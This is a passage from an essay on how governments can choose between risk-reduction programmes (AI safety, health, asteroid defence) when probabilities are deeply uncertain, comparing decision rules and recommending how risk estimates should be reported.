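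| Worst case, counting all expected deaths | AI |
| Worst case, counting lives saved | Health |
| Reject only what loses everywhere | Anything except asteroids |
| At least 10,000 lives saved across the range | Health or the split |
| Never more than 25,000 lives behind the best option | AI |

None of the rules picks the asteroid programme, because the health programme saves more lives at every probability. (If it cost a twentieth as much, the asteroid programme would save slightly more lives for the money.)

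The worst-case rule gives opposite answers depending on what the government counts. If it counts all expected deaths, the worst case for every option is an AI risk of 10%. The AI programme would then reduce expected deaths from 800 million to 720 million, a far larger reduction than any other option would achieve. If the government counts only the lives that each programme saves, the worst case for the AI programme is a risk of one in a million, at which it would save 800 lives. The standard form of the rule compares whole outcomes, so the first count is the proper one, but an official who has to defend the spending may prefer the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a policy be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible is close to the second count.

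Robust satisficing depends just as much on what "good enough" means. RAND's researchers usually define it by *regret*, the gap between an option and the best one available in the same circumstances. The AI programme does well by that standard because it never saves more than 19,200 fewer lives than the best option, while the health programme can save nearly 80 million fewer. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because under regret, adding an option can change which of the others pass. They also argue that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe. But in this example, under a fixed standard of 10,000 lives, saving 80 million counts no more than saving 10,000.

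Robust satisficing also requires a way to compare options that are good enough in only part of the probability range. The AI programme saves at least 10,000 lives whenever the risk is above 1 in 80,000, which covers 99.99% of the range measured in percentage points but 78% measured in orders of magnitude. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such measure amounts to a second-order probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid. They think the rule's defenders may have an answer, but aren't sure it will persuade people.

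Maximality leaves the government free to choose any of the other three options, which can lead to a poor result over a series of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin that could be biased to any degree. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but someone who judges them separately may refuse one and then the other. Elga took this as an argument for exact probabilities. Other philosophers showed that some rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, and he has acknowledged this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting a measure that helps only if AI progress is fast, and later rejecting one that helps only if it is slow, when adopting both would have helped in either case.

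The example counts only people alive now. If the government also counted 1,000 future people for each of them, the AI programme would beat the health programme at any risk above 1 in 40 million, which includes every value in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is.

### What narrowing the range would be worth

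If researchers could show that the risk from AI was at least 1 in 10,000, the AI programme would save the most lives at every probability left in the range. People using the expected-value, worst-case or maximality rule would then all choose it. If researchers showed instead that the risk was at most 1 in 100,000, they would all choose the health programme. Whether people who use different rules can agree therefore depends as much on the bottom of the range as on the top, even though the top largely determines the mean.

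For someone who averages over the range, a more precise probability is worth little here. If the risk is at its lowest, funding the AI programme saves 19,200 fewer lives than funding the alternative, so learning the true risk can't be worth more than that if it only helps the government choose between these programmes. If the official treats every probability from 0 to 10% as equally likely, learning the true risk is worth about three lives on average, because it would almost never change the decision. If the official instead gives equal weight to each order of magnitude from one in a million to 10%, it is worth about 3,900.

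Research is worth far more if it makes the programme more effective. Suppose it doubled the share of the risk that the AI programme removes, from a tenth to a fifth. That would save another 80,000 expected lives if the average risk is 0.01%, and another 7 million if it is 0.87%.

The statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that new information has positive expected value for someone with exact probabilities. His result holds only partly for someone who uses a range of probabilities, because a discovery can widen the range.

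### How to report an estimate

An estimate used to guide a decision should state the event, the period and the safeguards it assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why the safeguards are hard to specify for AI. The risk from asteroids if nobody intervenes is well defined, but without human activity there would be no AI and no risk from it. Companies also make their systems more controllable as part of normal product development, so it isn't clear what "no safeguards" would mean. A forecaster can at least say whether the figure assumes today's laws and practices, stronger ones or none.

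Readers also need to know whose view the figure expresses and what kind of range it is. They can still misunderstand a number on its own. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her 15% estimate as a sign of techno-optimism, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

Anyone estimating a risk should report its likelihood separately from their confidence in the estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, does this with two scales. One has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The other has ten terms for likelihood, each corresponding to a set range of probabilities. An author can then report a small probability with high confidence, such as the chance that a well-tracked asteroid will hit the Earth next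 year, or with hardly any confidence.

Rewritten in this form, the "0-10%" of 2015 might look like this:

| Item | Entry for artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Event | AI ends all human life, or causes a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers |
| Period | 100 years from 2015 |
| Assumed safeguards | Not stated; the people who supplied the estimates may have assumed different ones |
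| Whose view | Pamlin and Armstrong's summary of existing assessments, including a 2008 conference poll and a 2013 blog discussion |
| Kind of range | Spread of opinion, so 5% is not a best estimate |
| Likelihood | From near zero, with no lower limit given, to 10% |
| Confidence | Very low: no past cases, no agreed model and few sources |

If space is limited, the entry for artificial intelligence could read "opinions from near zero to 10% over a century, very low confidence". The asteroid entry could read "0.00013% over a century, medium confidence", with a note that the impact rate is based on counts and the chance that nobody survives is based on judgement.
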